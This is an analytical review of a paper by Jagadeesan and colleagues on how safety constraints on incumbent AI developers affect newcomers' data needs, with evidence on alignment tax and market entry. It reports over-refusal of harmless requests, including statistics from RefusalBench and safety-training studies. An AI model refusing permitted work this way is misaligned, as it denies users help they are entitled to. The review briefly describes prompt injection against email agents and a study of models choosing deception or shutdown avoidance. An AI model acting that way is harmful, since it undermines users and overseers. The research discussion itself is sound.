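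Theorem 1 depends less on the regression model than it might seem to. The incumbent has unlimited data, so its loss follows from simple algebra, with no learning curve to estimate. The newcomer trains on only one kind of answer, and in that case regression reproduces the learning curves measured in language models. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave to future work whether regression also does so when a company with limited data trains on a mix of useful and safe answers.

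### When safe answers are also useful

The incumbent is at a disadvantage only because the safest answer differs from the most useful one. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a correlation, ρ, to measure how closely the two agree. The distance between them, L, is proportional to 1 − ρ, so it shrinks as agreement increases.

In one example, the correlation starts at 0.5, with L = 1 and τ = 0.64. The incumbent labels 80% of its data for usefulness and has a performance loss of 0.04. Researchers then find a way to make safe answers more helpful, such as explaining the risk of combining two medicines instead of refusing to discuss it. This raises the correlation to 0.595 and lowers L to 0.81.

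The incumbent's safe labels now pull its answers less far from the useful ones. It also needs fewer safe labels, since it can label 89% of its data for usefulness and still meet the constraint. Its loss falls to (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. The newcomer doesn't benefit, because it wasn't using safe answers, and it now needs 59 times as much data to keep up with the incumbent.

If the correlation rises further, to 0.68, L falls to 0.64, which equals τ, so a model trained only for usefulness is safe enough for the public. The incumbent then labels all its data for usefulness and its loss is zero, so no finite amount of data lets the newcomer match it. Progress in making safe models useful would thus help users but hurt newcomers, at least those whose main advantage is that they can be less careful.

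Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example of a safety goal that might not conflict with usefulness. The goal is for a model to perform well for several groups of people. If one model could serve all of them perfectly, an incumbent with unlimited data would keep every user, however closely the public watched it.

The size of this effect depends on treating reputational damage as a fixed limit. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest also studying a company that minimises a weighted sum of its performance loss and its safety violation. If the incumbent weights the safety violation a quarter as heavily as the performance loss, it labels 80% of its data for usefulness whatever L is, because both losses shrink together. Its performance loss at L = 1 is 0.04, as before, but when L falls to 0.81, that loss falls only to about 0.032, and the threshold rises by a factor of 1.9 instead of 59.

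In this version the newcomer can still enter with a finite amount of data as long as safety and usefulness conflict at all. A fixed limit suits a regulator's standard or a scandal that a company either causes or avoids, while a weighted sum suits customers who leave gradually as a model gets less safe. Closer agreement between safety and usefulness helps the incumbent in both versions, but the threshold changes by very large amounts only under the fixed limit.

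### What users get from the newcomer

A newcomer that reaches the threshold does so by being less safe. In the example with τ = 0.64, the incumbent's safety violation is 0.64 and the newcomer's is 1, or 56% higher. (Jagadeesan and colleagues simplify by calculating the violation as if each company had unlimited data, so it depends only on α. An appendix extends Theorem 1 to a version without this simplification.) At the threshold, a user who switches gets a model that is less safe and no more useful. Users get more useful answers only if the newcomer has more data than the threshold requires.

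Users switch anyway because Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that they don't care how safe a model is once its developer has met its safety constraint, and the newcomer's constraint allows anything. Suppose instead that users themselves gave the safety violation a quarter of the weight they gave to performance loss. With L = 1, the most attractive model for them would have α = 0.8. The incumbent would choose that value even without public scrutiny, so its constraint would not put it at a disadvantage. A newcomer would have to offer the same mixture to compete, and with less data its model would be worse.

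Jagadeesan and colleagues expect differences between users to help newcomers overall. A newcomer could specialise in one group's questions, or serve people who value safety differently from the majority. This is plausible if tastes vary widely. But if nearly everyone values safety to some degree, the newcomer loses much of its advantage under Theorem 1, which depends on users caring less about safety than the public and regulators who scrutinise the incumbent.

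### Profit and survival

A newcomer that wins users may still lose money. In the model, companies compete on performance, not price, and data cost nothing. Suppose instead that the cost of entry is proportional to the data required. If entry costs $1 million when the incumbent's τ is 0.64, it costs about $59 million when τ is 0.81. The data requirement is finite in both cases, but a newcomer expecting $10 million in profit before entry costs would enter only in the first.

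*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats profit more explicitly in its analysis of two AI developers competing to supply a business. The second developer enters only if it can win the customer and earn enough to cover its entry cost. If it couldn't cover that cost even after winning the customer, it stays out, and the incumbent can charge a high fee. If it could, the incumbent can still keep it out by committing in advance to a fee so low that the customer wouldn't switch.

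An incumbent that worries about its reputation could respond in the same way, by cutting its price instead of making its model less safe. A newcomer with a slightly more useful model might then win no customers. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that price could also help the newcomer, since a small company might enter with a worse model at a lower price, although the incumbent could copy that too. They don't calculate which effect is larger.

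The model also doesn't show whether the newcomer survives, because it covers only a single moment, in which every user moves to the newcomer and the incumbent doesn't react. A newcomer that serves the whole market may lose the leniency shown to small companies. If its constraint tightened to 0.64 while the incumbent's stayed the same, it would have to label a fifth of its data with safe answers. Its performance loss would then be the incumbent's 0.04 plus the error from having limited data, so every user would go back to the incumbent.

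The newcomer might avoid this by collecting data from its new users while it leads, as incumbents do. That would narrow the gap but never close it against a rival with unlimited data. The newcomer would fare better if scrutiny of the incumbent eased once it had lost its users, or if customers found a second switch troublesome. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each company's reputation changed with its size, but the model holds reputations fixed.

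## What changes when the incumbent's data are limited or the newcomer must also be safe?

Real developers have limited data, and most newcomers face some scrutiny, so Jagadeesan and colleagues relax their two extreme assumptions one at a time. If the incumbent's data are limited, its model is worse and the newcomer needs less data to match it. If the newcomer also has a safety constraint, it needs more data, and the amount rises steeply as that constraint approaches the incumbent's.

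Unlike Theorem 1, both results depend on how fast a model improves when it learns from a mixture of useful and safe answers.

### Why a mixture of answers takes more data

In the example about combining two medicines, the most useful answer was 10 and the safest was 0. An incumbent with unlimited data and 80% useful labels answered 8. The model can only reach 8 by averaging over many similar questions, some labelled 10 and some labelled 0.

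If the model has few examples and is flexible enough to fit them all exactly, it will give each new question the label of the example it resembles, either 10 or 0. About a fifth of its answers are then 10 away from the most useful one, so its average squared error is 20 instead of 4. The safe labels act like random noise in the data, a comparison Jagadeesan and colleagues also make.

Ridge regression can prevent this with its penalty on large weights, which is also called the regulariser. Some features vary a lot between questions and others hardly at all. A larger penalty makes the model rely on the features that vary most and largely ignore the rest. Let K be the number of features the model can still use freely, which can't exceed the number of examples, N. Theorem 7 then gives the performance loss, up to constants, as the sum of three errors:

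K^(−ν) + (1 − α)²(1 − ρ) + (1 − α)(1 − ρ)K/N

As before, α is the share of data labelled for usefulness, ρ is the correlation between useful and safe answers, and ν is the exponent of the scaling law. (The paper writes the theorem in terms of the size of the penalty, which determines K.)

The finite data error, K^(−ν), comes from the features the model does not use. The mixture error, (1 − α)²(1 − ρ), comes from aiming at 8 instead of 10, and no amount of data removes it. The overfitting error, (1 − α)(1 − ρ)K/N, comes from reproducing individual safe answers instead of averaging over them. It grows with the number of features the model uses and shrinks with the number of examples.

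The penalty has to balance the finite data error against the overfitting error. For an incumbent with 10,000 examples, α = 0.8, ρ = 0, ν = 0.34 and all constants set to 1, the errors are:

| Features in use, K | Finite data error | Mixture error | Overfitting error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.209 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.251 |
| 1,400 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.153 |
| 3,200 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.168 |
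| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.284 |

Total error is lowest at around 1,400 features. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead choose the penalty that makes the finite data error and the overfitting error equal, which here happens at about 3,200 features. The total error is then slightly higher, but it scales the same way with the amount of data, and their theorems describe only that scaling.

A newcomer that uses only useful answers has no overfitting error, because 1 − α is zero. It can use as many features as its data allow and doesn't need a penalty. An incumbent that dropped the penalty would stay at a loss of about 0.2, five times the mixture error, however much data it collected.

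### Three ranges of data

Theorem 2 follows from which of the three errors is largest, and that depends on how much data the company has. In the example, a different error becomes largest at about 114 data points and again at about 65,000.

With fewer than 114 examples, the finite data error is above 0.2, the most that overfitting can add. In this range, the loss falls as examples are added with the usual exponent of 0.34, as it would if every label were useful. A company with so little data therefore loses almost no performance by labelling a fifth of it with safe answers.

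Between 114 and 65,000 examples, the company has to reduce both the finite data error and the overfitting error. Halving the finite data error takes 7.7 times as many features. Halving the overfitting error as well requires half as many features per example, so the company needs 15.4 times as many examples. If it only had to give useful answers, 7.7 times as many examples would be enough. The exponent in this range is ν/(ν + 1), or about 0.25.

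Above 65,000 examples, the mixture error of 0.04 is the largest of the three errors. More data still reduce the other two, but the total can't fall below 0.04, so the theorem gives an exponent of zero.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, had already analysed ridge regression on two data sources with different right answers, the second a substitute for data that were hard to get. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind treated all features as equally variable and used a fixed penalty or none. They found the slowdown by letting some features vary more than others and adjusting the penalty to the amount of data.

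### How much an incumbent's extra data are worth

Theorem 4 gives the newcomer's requirement when the incumbent's data are limited and the newcomer has no safety constraint. The newcomer's loss is N^(−ν), where N is now the newcomer's own data. Setting this equal to the incumbent's loss in each range gives three results, where M is the amount of data the incumbent has:

- If M is below 114, the newcomer needs about M examples.
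- If M is between 114 and 65,000, it needs (M / ((1 − α)(1 − ρ)))^(1/(ν + 1)) examples, which here is (5M)^0.75.
- If M is above 65,000, it needs the same 13,000 examples as in Theorem 1, because the incumbent's loss is already close to what it would be with unlimited data.

The requirement therefore grows as the incumbent's data to the power 1, then about 0.75, then 0:

| Incumbent's data | Data the newcomer needs | Newcomer's data as a share of the incumbent's |
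|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 13,000 | 1.3% |

The 3,200 in this table matches the 3,200 features in the earlier one. An incumbent with 10,000 examples must limit its model to about 3,200 features to avoid reproducing individual safe answers. A newcomer with 3,200 useful examples can use as many features.

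In this model, the stricter constraint doesn't put a small incumbent at a disadvantage. The newcomer gains an advantage only once the incumbent has enough data for overfitting to matter, and that advantage grows as the incumbent adds data. If an incumbent goes from 100,000 examples to a million, it pays for 900,000 more and the newcomer's requirement stays the same. In the middle range, ten times as much data for the incumbent raises the newcomer's requirement 5.6-fold. The extra data still protect the incumbent there, but the total cost of its data rises tenfold if each example has the same price.

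The counts in the table are much less reliable than the exponents, because Theorem 4 keeps only the largest error in each range and ignores constants. If all three errors are added instead, and the incumbent chooses the best penalty, a newcomer needs about 250 examples, not 3,200, to match an incumbent with 10,000. To match an incumbent with a million, it needs about 2,000, not 13,000. But the constants in this calculation are just as arbitrary.

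The exponent ν affects where the newcomer's data requirement stops growing more than how it grows. The middle power is 0.73 with the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for data, and 0.78 with the original estimate of 0.28. But the most data a newcomer could ever need rises from about 6,600 examples when ν is 0.37 to about 81,000 when it is 0.28. The point at which the incumbent's extra data stop mattering rises from about 33,000 examples to about 400,000.

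The same exponent may also not fit both companies. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that scaling exponents can depend on how a company processes its data and how its network learns, so a newcomer that filters its data differently from the incumbent could improve faster or slower. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the usual formulas, which treat model size and data as separate sources of error, fit badly when a model is very large or very small for its data. The newcomer in Theorem 4 is an extreme case, with unlimited features and few examples.

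Nobody has checked whether language models trained on a mixture of useful and safe answers slow down as Theorem 2 predicts. If they don't need the same protection against overfitting, the middle range could disappear. The newcomer would then need as much data as the incumbent until the incumbent's loss approached its limit, and the requirement would level off at 13,000 as before.

### A newcomer with a looser constraint

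Theorem 5 again assumes an incumbent with unlimited data, but the newcomer now has a looser safety constraint than the incumbent's instead of none. The newcomer therefore has to label some of its data with safe answers. As a result, it has a mixture error that it can't remove, and it also has to guard against overfitting.

Suppose the incumbent's constraint is 0.64 and the newcomer's is 0.81, with L = 1 and uncorrelated objectives. The incumbent's loss is again 0.04. The newcomer can label 90% of its data for usefulness, so its loss would be 0.01 even with unlimited data. To match the incumbent, it has to keep the additional loss from limited data below 0.03. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this difference between the two losses D.

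Theorem 2 is too coarse for this calculation because it gives the total loss only up to a constant, which can easily be larger than D. Theorem 3 therefore describes the excess loss, which is the loss beyond what the company would have with unlimited data. At ν = 0.34, the excess falls with exponent 0.34 at first and 0.25 later. Unlike the total loss, it never stops falling, so the newcomer can always get below D by collecting enough data.

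In the range where the exponent is 0.25, the newcomer's requirement is

N = (1 − α)(1 − ρ) × D^(−(ν + 1)/ν)

where α is the newcomer's own share of useful labels. For the example, this is 0.1 × 0.03^(−3.94), or about 100,000 examples. Without a constraint, the newcomer would have needed 13,000. If the smaller D were its only problem, it would need about 30,000, and overfitting accounts for the rest of the increase.

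| Newcomer's safety constraint | Share it labels for usefulness | Its loss with unlimited data | D | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.9025 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0375 | 21,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 0.7225 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.0175 | 1.3 million |
| 0.6561 | 0.81 | 0.0361 | 0.0039 | 590 million |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 | No finite amount is enough |

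A very light constraint only slightly increases the number of examples the newcomer needs. While the constraint is at or above about 0.92, D is large compared with the overfitting error, and the newcomer needs at most about 14,500 examples. Below 0.92, each halving of D multiplies that number by about 15, with a small further increase because the newcomer uses more safe labels. As the two constraints converge, D approaches zero and the number of examples needed grows without limit.

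The last rows of the table depend on the incumbent having unlimited data. If the incumbent's data are limited, the newcomer never needs more data than the incumbent has, because with the same amount and a looser constraint it could copy the incumbent's choices and get an equally good model. For example, a newcomer with a constraint of 0.7225 needs 1.3 million examples to match an incumbent with unlimited data, but at most a million to match an incumbent with a million.

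Jagadeesan and colleagues don't work out the case where the incumbent's data are limited and the newcomer also has a safety constraint, but their Theorem 2 gives a rough answer. In the range where the exponent is 0.25, a company's loss depends on its amount of data divided by its share of safe labels. An incumbent with 10,000 examples and 20% safe labels would therefore lose its lead to a newcomer with 5,000 examples and 10% safe labels, or with 7,500 and 15%. If the newcomer also had 20% safe labels, it would need 10,000 examples. A stricter constraint therefore gradually removes the newcomer's advantage over an incumbent with limited data, but the amount of data the newcomer needs stays finite.

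### The exponent that can't occur

By the paper's definitions, the power of D in the newcomer's requirement in Theorem 5 rises from 2.94 to 3.94 at ν = 0.34 and goes no higher, although the paper's text also gives "potentially even larger" values as the constraints converge.

The possible third range comes from an additional error in Theorem 3. With limited data, the model also learns the mixture of the two answers imperfectly, and the resulting error falls with its own exponent, ν′. The two exponents are

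ν = the smaller of 2(1 + γ) and δ + γ

ν′ = the smaller of 1 + γ and δ + γ

Here γ is positive and larger when the features' variation falls off faster, and δ is larger when the features' influence on the right answers falls off faster. If δ is 1 or less, both exponents equal δ + γ, and the additional error never changes how fast the excess loss falls. The third range exists only if δ is above 1. In that case ν is also above 1, because 2(1 + γ) and δ + γ both are, so a ν of 0.34 rules out the third range.

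Markets where the third range does occur are easier to enter. For example, if γ = 1 and δ = 2.5, then ν is 3.5 and ν′ is 2. The power of D is then 0.29 in the first range, 1.29 in the second and 1.5 in the third, all well below 3.94. In the third range, halving D raises the newcomer's requirement to about 2.8 times its previous level.

The low value of δ also creates a gap in the proof. Theorem 7 derives its three errors from a formula that approximates the loss of a real regression. To justify the approximation, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the squared weights in the true answer have a finite sum. With an unlimited number of features, their other assumptions make the expected sum finite only if δ is above 1, so their justification doesn't cover ν = 0.34. They acknowledge that real data often violate this assumption and suspect that a different version of the mathematics would give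 the same scaling laws. They don't calculate how far the formula may be from the true loss. The theorems describe the formula's behavior exactly, up to constants, but the paper doesn't prove the further step needed to apply them to language models.

### When safety also depends on the amount of data

So far, a company's safety violation has depended only on its share of useful labels, as if it had unlimited data. A model trained on few examples misses the safe target as well as the useful one, so its real violation could be higher or lower. Appendix E of the paper calculates the violation from the company's actual data and penalty.

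Theorem 1 stays the same because its incumbent has unlimited data and its newcomer has no constraint to meet. For Theorems 4 and 5, the appendix gives only an upper limit on the newcomer's requirement, and only when δ is 1 or less. This includes the case of ν = 0.34.

In Theorem 4, limited data might help the incumbent meet its constraint. For instance, a strong penalty pulls all the model's answers towards zero, which can bring them closer to the safe answers. The incumbent might then be able to label more of its data for usefulness. The proof allows for this by assuming that a company otherwise limited to 80% useful labels could use up to about 92%. With constants again set to 1, the newcomer then needs at most 6,200 examples against an incumbent with 10,000, and at most 190,000 against one with a million. The newcomer can still enter with less data, but its guaranteed advantage is much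 smaller than in the simpler version.

The upper limit is probably too pessimistic. It levels off at 2.2 million examples as the incumbent's data increase, whereas Theorem 1, which still holds, puts the requirement against an incumbent with unlimited data at 13,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues also expect some of the difference to come from their proof method and leave a more precise result to future work.

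In Theorem 5, limited data can push the newcomer over its safety constraint, so it needs a margin for error on safety as well as on performance. If the incumbent's constraint is 0.64 and the newcomer's is 0.81, the newcomer can label 88.5% of its data for usefulness instead of 90%. With unlimited data, its safety violation would then be 0.783 and its performance loss 0.013, each 0.027 below the newcomer's constraint and the incumbent's loss, respectively. The newcomer needs enough data to keep the additional error within both margins. The upper limit on that amount is about 180,000 examples, compared with 100,000 when safety didn't depend on data.

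A company with very little data may also be unable to meet its safety constraint, whatever labels and penalty it chooses. In the simpler version, any newcomer could be safe enough by using more safe labels, and a shortage of data only made its model less useful. Here, a shortage of data can also make a newcomer's model too unreliable to be safe, which keeps the newcomer out even if users would have accepted less useful answers.

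## Does safety cost performance, and is data what newcomers lack?

The entry model assumes that safety makes an incumbent's AI less useful and that a newcomer lacks only data. Under these assumptions, a newcomer with little data can beat a data-rich incumbent. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the loss of usefulness ranged from almost nothing to most of a model's reasoning ability, depending on how researchers trained for safety. The assumption about data also looks doubtful, since at least one recent newcomer seems to have needed computing power more than data of its own.

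### The alignment tax in 2022

Jagadeesan and colleagues take the term "alignment tax" from a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, although researchers were already using it in 2021. In that experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. The model became better at following instructions but worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in restored much of the lost performance.

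The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Small models got worse at standard tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well as before or better. If safety training reduces performance less in larger models, incumbents probably lose the least, which is a problem for the entry model.

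### Reasoning ability

The largest performance losses on record come from reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained one such model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses: SafeChain, which includes long reasoning before each response, and DirectRefusal, which gives a short, fixed thought and then a refusal.

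DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60% to under 1%, but it halved the model's average score on three maths and science tests. The new score was below the 40.8 the model had scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time.

Later work suggests that much of this damage is avoidable. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text written by another model. They had a smaller model rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Its reasoning score fell by 9 points instead of 39, and it still responded safely 96% of the time.

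*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to a further cause. A model's first ten or so tokens (words or pieces of words) largely determine whether it complies or refuses. Ordinary training weights every token in an example equally, so it also disturbs reasoning unrelated to safety. Fu and colleagues let the model write its own responses and corrected it where a copy given safety instructions would have continued differently. In five models, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples.

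In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. At each step, they calculate one adjustment that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. For example, if the safety adjustment would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that worsens it, they apply only the three-unit move.

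| Study | Model size and safety training | Capability score before | Capability score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion, DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion, SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion, DirectRefusal in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion, SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
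| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion, SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The studies use different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In the last row, the model's share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 56% to 100%, with no apparent loss of performance. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 86.6 to 85.3.

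Safety may still have limited performance even though the score didn't change, because Sun and colleagues trained their models on maths and code alongside the safety examples. A newcomer with no safety constraint could use all of that training for maths and code, and might score higher than 73.8. Entry depends on how the safety-trained models compare with such a newcomer's, but the paper's main results compare each model with its earlier version and with models trained by other safety methods.

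Even so, better methods make entry harder for a newcomer that relies on being less careful. Suppose test points could stand in for the entry model's performance loss, and an incumbent reduced its loss from 7 points to 0.7. At the exponent of 0.34, the newcomer would need about 870 times as much data to match it. Some loss may always remain, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other, which seems right given how widely the results vary.

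### Refusals

A model can keep its full reasoning ability and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones before safety training and 48% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the figure to 22%, still more than four times the original rate.

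*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests a way of steering a model towards safety while it is running. The steering raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. It barely affected scores for general knowledge and school maths, but it lowered scores for coding and using software tools. A developer that tested only knowledge and maths would have missed most of these drawbacks.

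Refusal tests use requests that models are likely to misclassify, so they exaggerate what an ordinary user would notice. If such requests make up 2% of a user's total, a rise in their refusal rate from 5% to 22% affects about one in 300 of the user's requests. That is unlikely to make many people switch. Biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary requests resemble harmful ones, have a much better reason to try a newcomer.

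Biologists face very different treatment from different companies' models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design questions. One model refused 0.1% of the time and another 94.6%. The company supplying the model predicted refusals, but the company's home region didn't. Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at judging risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at separating risky questions from harmless ones but ranked seventh for refusals.

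Anthropic's models were far more likely than others to refuse. Almost all of their refusals followed a few standard templates, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them more to the service around the models than to the models themselves. If that is correct, an incumbent could relax the filter for laboratories it has checked, without retraining its models. A newcomer that had won those laboratories by refusing less could quickly lose them.

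Incumbents can also replace refusals with partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI began rewarding models for giving as much help as they safely could. The new approach made models more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. In the entry model, this kind of progress raises the correlation between safe and useful answers, which makes entry harder.

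Reflection AI, a newcomer based in New York, faced the same trade-off. In October 2026 it released Beam, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones in the company's own tests. One stage of safety training made it 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones, though a later stage reversed much of this.

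Using a larger model helped Reflection, as it had helped Anthropic in 2022. In an early experiment, Reflection gave the same safety training to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger one refused about half as many harmless requests, but was 3.1% worse at handling harmful ones. A newcomer that can afford only a small model may therefore give up more performance for each improvement in safety than an incumbent does.

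### Reliability

Safety training can make a model more useful when it prevents failures that would hurt the customer. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email doesn't want the agent to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message, an attack known as prompt injection. Reflection trained Beam to resist these attacks and to avoid dangerous uses of software tools. Because this training also makes the model more useful, a newcomer gains no performance advantage by skipping it.

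In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% documents, written by other models, in which AI systems behave well. The share of test questions on which a model chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 9%. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points.

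Customers presumably prefer an assistant that doesn't deceive them. But choosing the honest option in a two-choice question is weak evidence that a model will finish real work more reliably. When Sun and colleagues stopped rewarding a model for keeping its answers consistent with its reasoning about safety, its coding score dropped from 33.7 to 30.1, though a difference that small could be chance.

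Refusals can also make a model less reliable. When software runs a task in many steps, one refusal stops every later step. Weidener and colleagues warn that this makes a cautious model a poor choice for running automated biology research, even if the answers it does give are excellent.

### How much safety data developers use

In the entry model's numerical examples, the incumbent labels a fifth of its data with safe answers. Developers appear to use much less. To make Beam safe, Reflection trained a separate copy of it and later merged what the copy had learned into the final version. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the worked examples used to train the copy, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in its later training.

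If the incumbent in the entry model needed 2% safe labels instead of 20%, its performance loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.0004, and the newcomer would need about 760,000 times as much data to match it. The model compares only loosely with real training, because it scatters safe labels at random over all questions. Developers choose questions where safety matters and often add them late in training, when a few examples can have a large effect. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse effectively. Still, a fifth is probably too high a share of useful labels for an incumbent to lose to safety.

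### The case for lasting concentration

The other assumption is that data determine who can enter. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite Vipra and Korinek (2023) for the worry that incumbents' data and computing power will keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models in particular to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, report a similar argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects high fixed costs to leave only a few firms able to compete.

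Beam shows that a newcomer can get web text for training without having a large number of users. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 13.7 trillion were unique and the rest were repeats of text the company considered valuable. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive, and from outside suppliers.

Reflection's staff also got more out of these pages by building their own software to sort and clean them. The usual filters for web text would have discarded 80–88% of the technical material the company kept from the web, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Engineers who can build such software can recover much more usable data, so a shortage of skilled staff can look like a shortage of data. The company has published much of its method, which should make the next newcomer's work easier.

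Computing power was harder to get. Beam's initial training took just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reflection then used about 10,500 of them for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. Together, the two runs used roughly 11 million chip-hours, which would cost about $55 million at an illustrative $5 an hour, before counting experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Reflection has computing agreements worth billions of dollars.

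Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as the initial training. It produced more than 100 million attempts for the model to learn from, and Beam was still improving when the run ended. Bengio and colleagues also observe that progress increasingly comes from work done after initial training. This shift weakens the incumbent's advantage in user data, because a company can generate attempts at coding or maths tasks without users, although it has to pay for the chips.

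A developer may still learn from conversations with users what they want and where its model disappoints them. A newcomer can't easily generate this information itself, and it matters more for a general chatbot than for a coding tool, whose output a computer can check.

The entry model leaves out computing power. A newcomer that needs less data also needs less computing power to process it, so the incumbent's safety constraint may lower both barriers. But if the newcomer can't afford a large enough AI model, neither extra data nor the incumbent's safety constraint will help it.

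### Starting from someone else's model

A newcomer can avoid most of the initial training by starting from an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reasoning model started as a model released by Alibaba, which its developers then trained on about 1,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model. Its average score on the maths and science tests rose from 40.8 to 63.4, but its share of harmful answers also rose, from 17% to 60%. This route therefore produced the kind of newcomer that the entry model describes, more capable and less safe.

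The 1,000 examples were enough only because Alibaba had already trained its model on a vast amount of text. Open weights thus move the cost of data and computing to the company that releases them. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that companies share their work only if they expect to gain enough from it. A newcomer that depends on free models is vulnerable if companies stop releasing them, and its competitors can download the same models.

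Training on a stronger model's outputs, as these developers did with R1's solutions, is called distillation. Developers often distil their own models, and Reflection used a form of distillation to merge its safety training into Beam. Distillation is contentious when a company distils a competitor's model, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

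In the entry model, a newcomer can get close to the incumbent's performance through distillation alone but can never match it. Suppose the most useful answer is 10 and the incumbent's model answers 8 for safety. A newcomer that trains only on the incumbent's answers will learn to answer 8, and its performance loss will be the incumbent's loss plus an error from limited data. To win users on performance, it needs another source of better answers to the questions where the incumbent trades usefulness for safety. In practice, it could start by discarding the incumbent's refusals.

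### When users don't need the best model

All of the entry theorems assume that every user picks the most useful model available. Many customers instead choose by price among models that are good enough for a particular job. Suppose they accept any performance loss up to 0.1. With the same constants as before, a newcomer without a safety constraint needs about 870 examples to satisfy them, compared with 13,000 to match an incumbent whose loss is 0.04. If the incumbent's safety constraint loosens and its loss falls to 0.01, matching it takes 760,000 examples, but satisfying these customers still takes about 870.

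The newcomer can then also be safe. With the same constraint as the incumbent, 0.64, its loss with unlimited data would be 0.04, well below 0.1, and it could satisfy these customers with about 13,000 examples, although it could never match an incumbent with unlimited data. The newcomer therefore doesn't need the public to be more lenient with it to compete for such customers. Leniency might still save it the expense of safety work, which matters when companies compete on price.

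Reflection is counting on customers like these. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens, not cheaper tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam trails the best Chinese models on a widely used test of computer tasks. The company hopes businesses will care more about the cost of a finished task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. For example, if a model priced at $2 per million tokens needs 100,000 tokens for a task, the task costs 20 cents, while a model at half the price that needs 300,000 tokens for the same task costs 30 cents.

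Reflection says Beam runs on a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class use. Savings like these let a newcomer charge less, but the incumbent can look for the same savings, and customers may come to expect more as the best models improve. A newcomer selling an ordinary model at a low price could attract many users and still earn too little to pay for its next model.

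Specialising offers some protection from this. For instance, a company could serve only protein designers and concentrate its data and computing power on their questions. Reflection's niche is being American and open, and Forlini reports that the company already has deals with several US government agencies. Customers like these may value control over the model more than slightly higher test scores. They may also be less forgiving of a safety failure than the public. If so, a newcomer that depends on them has little freedom to be careless.

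## How much business do AI companies lose after safety failures, and do small ones lose less?

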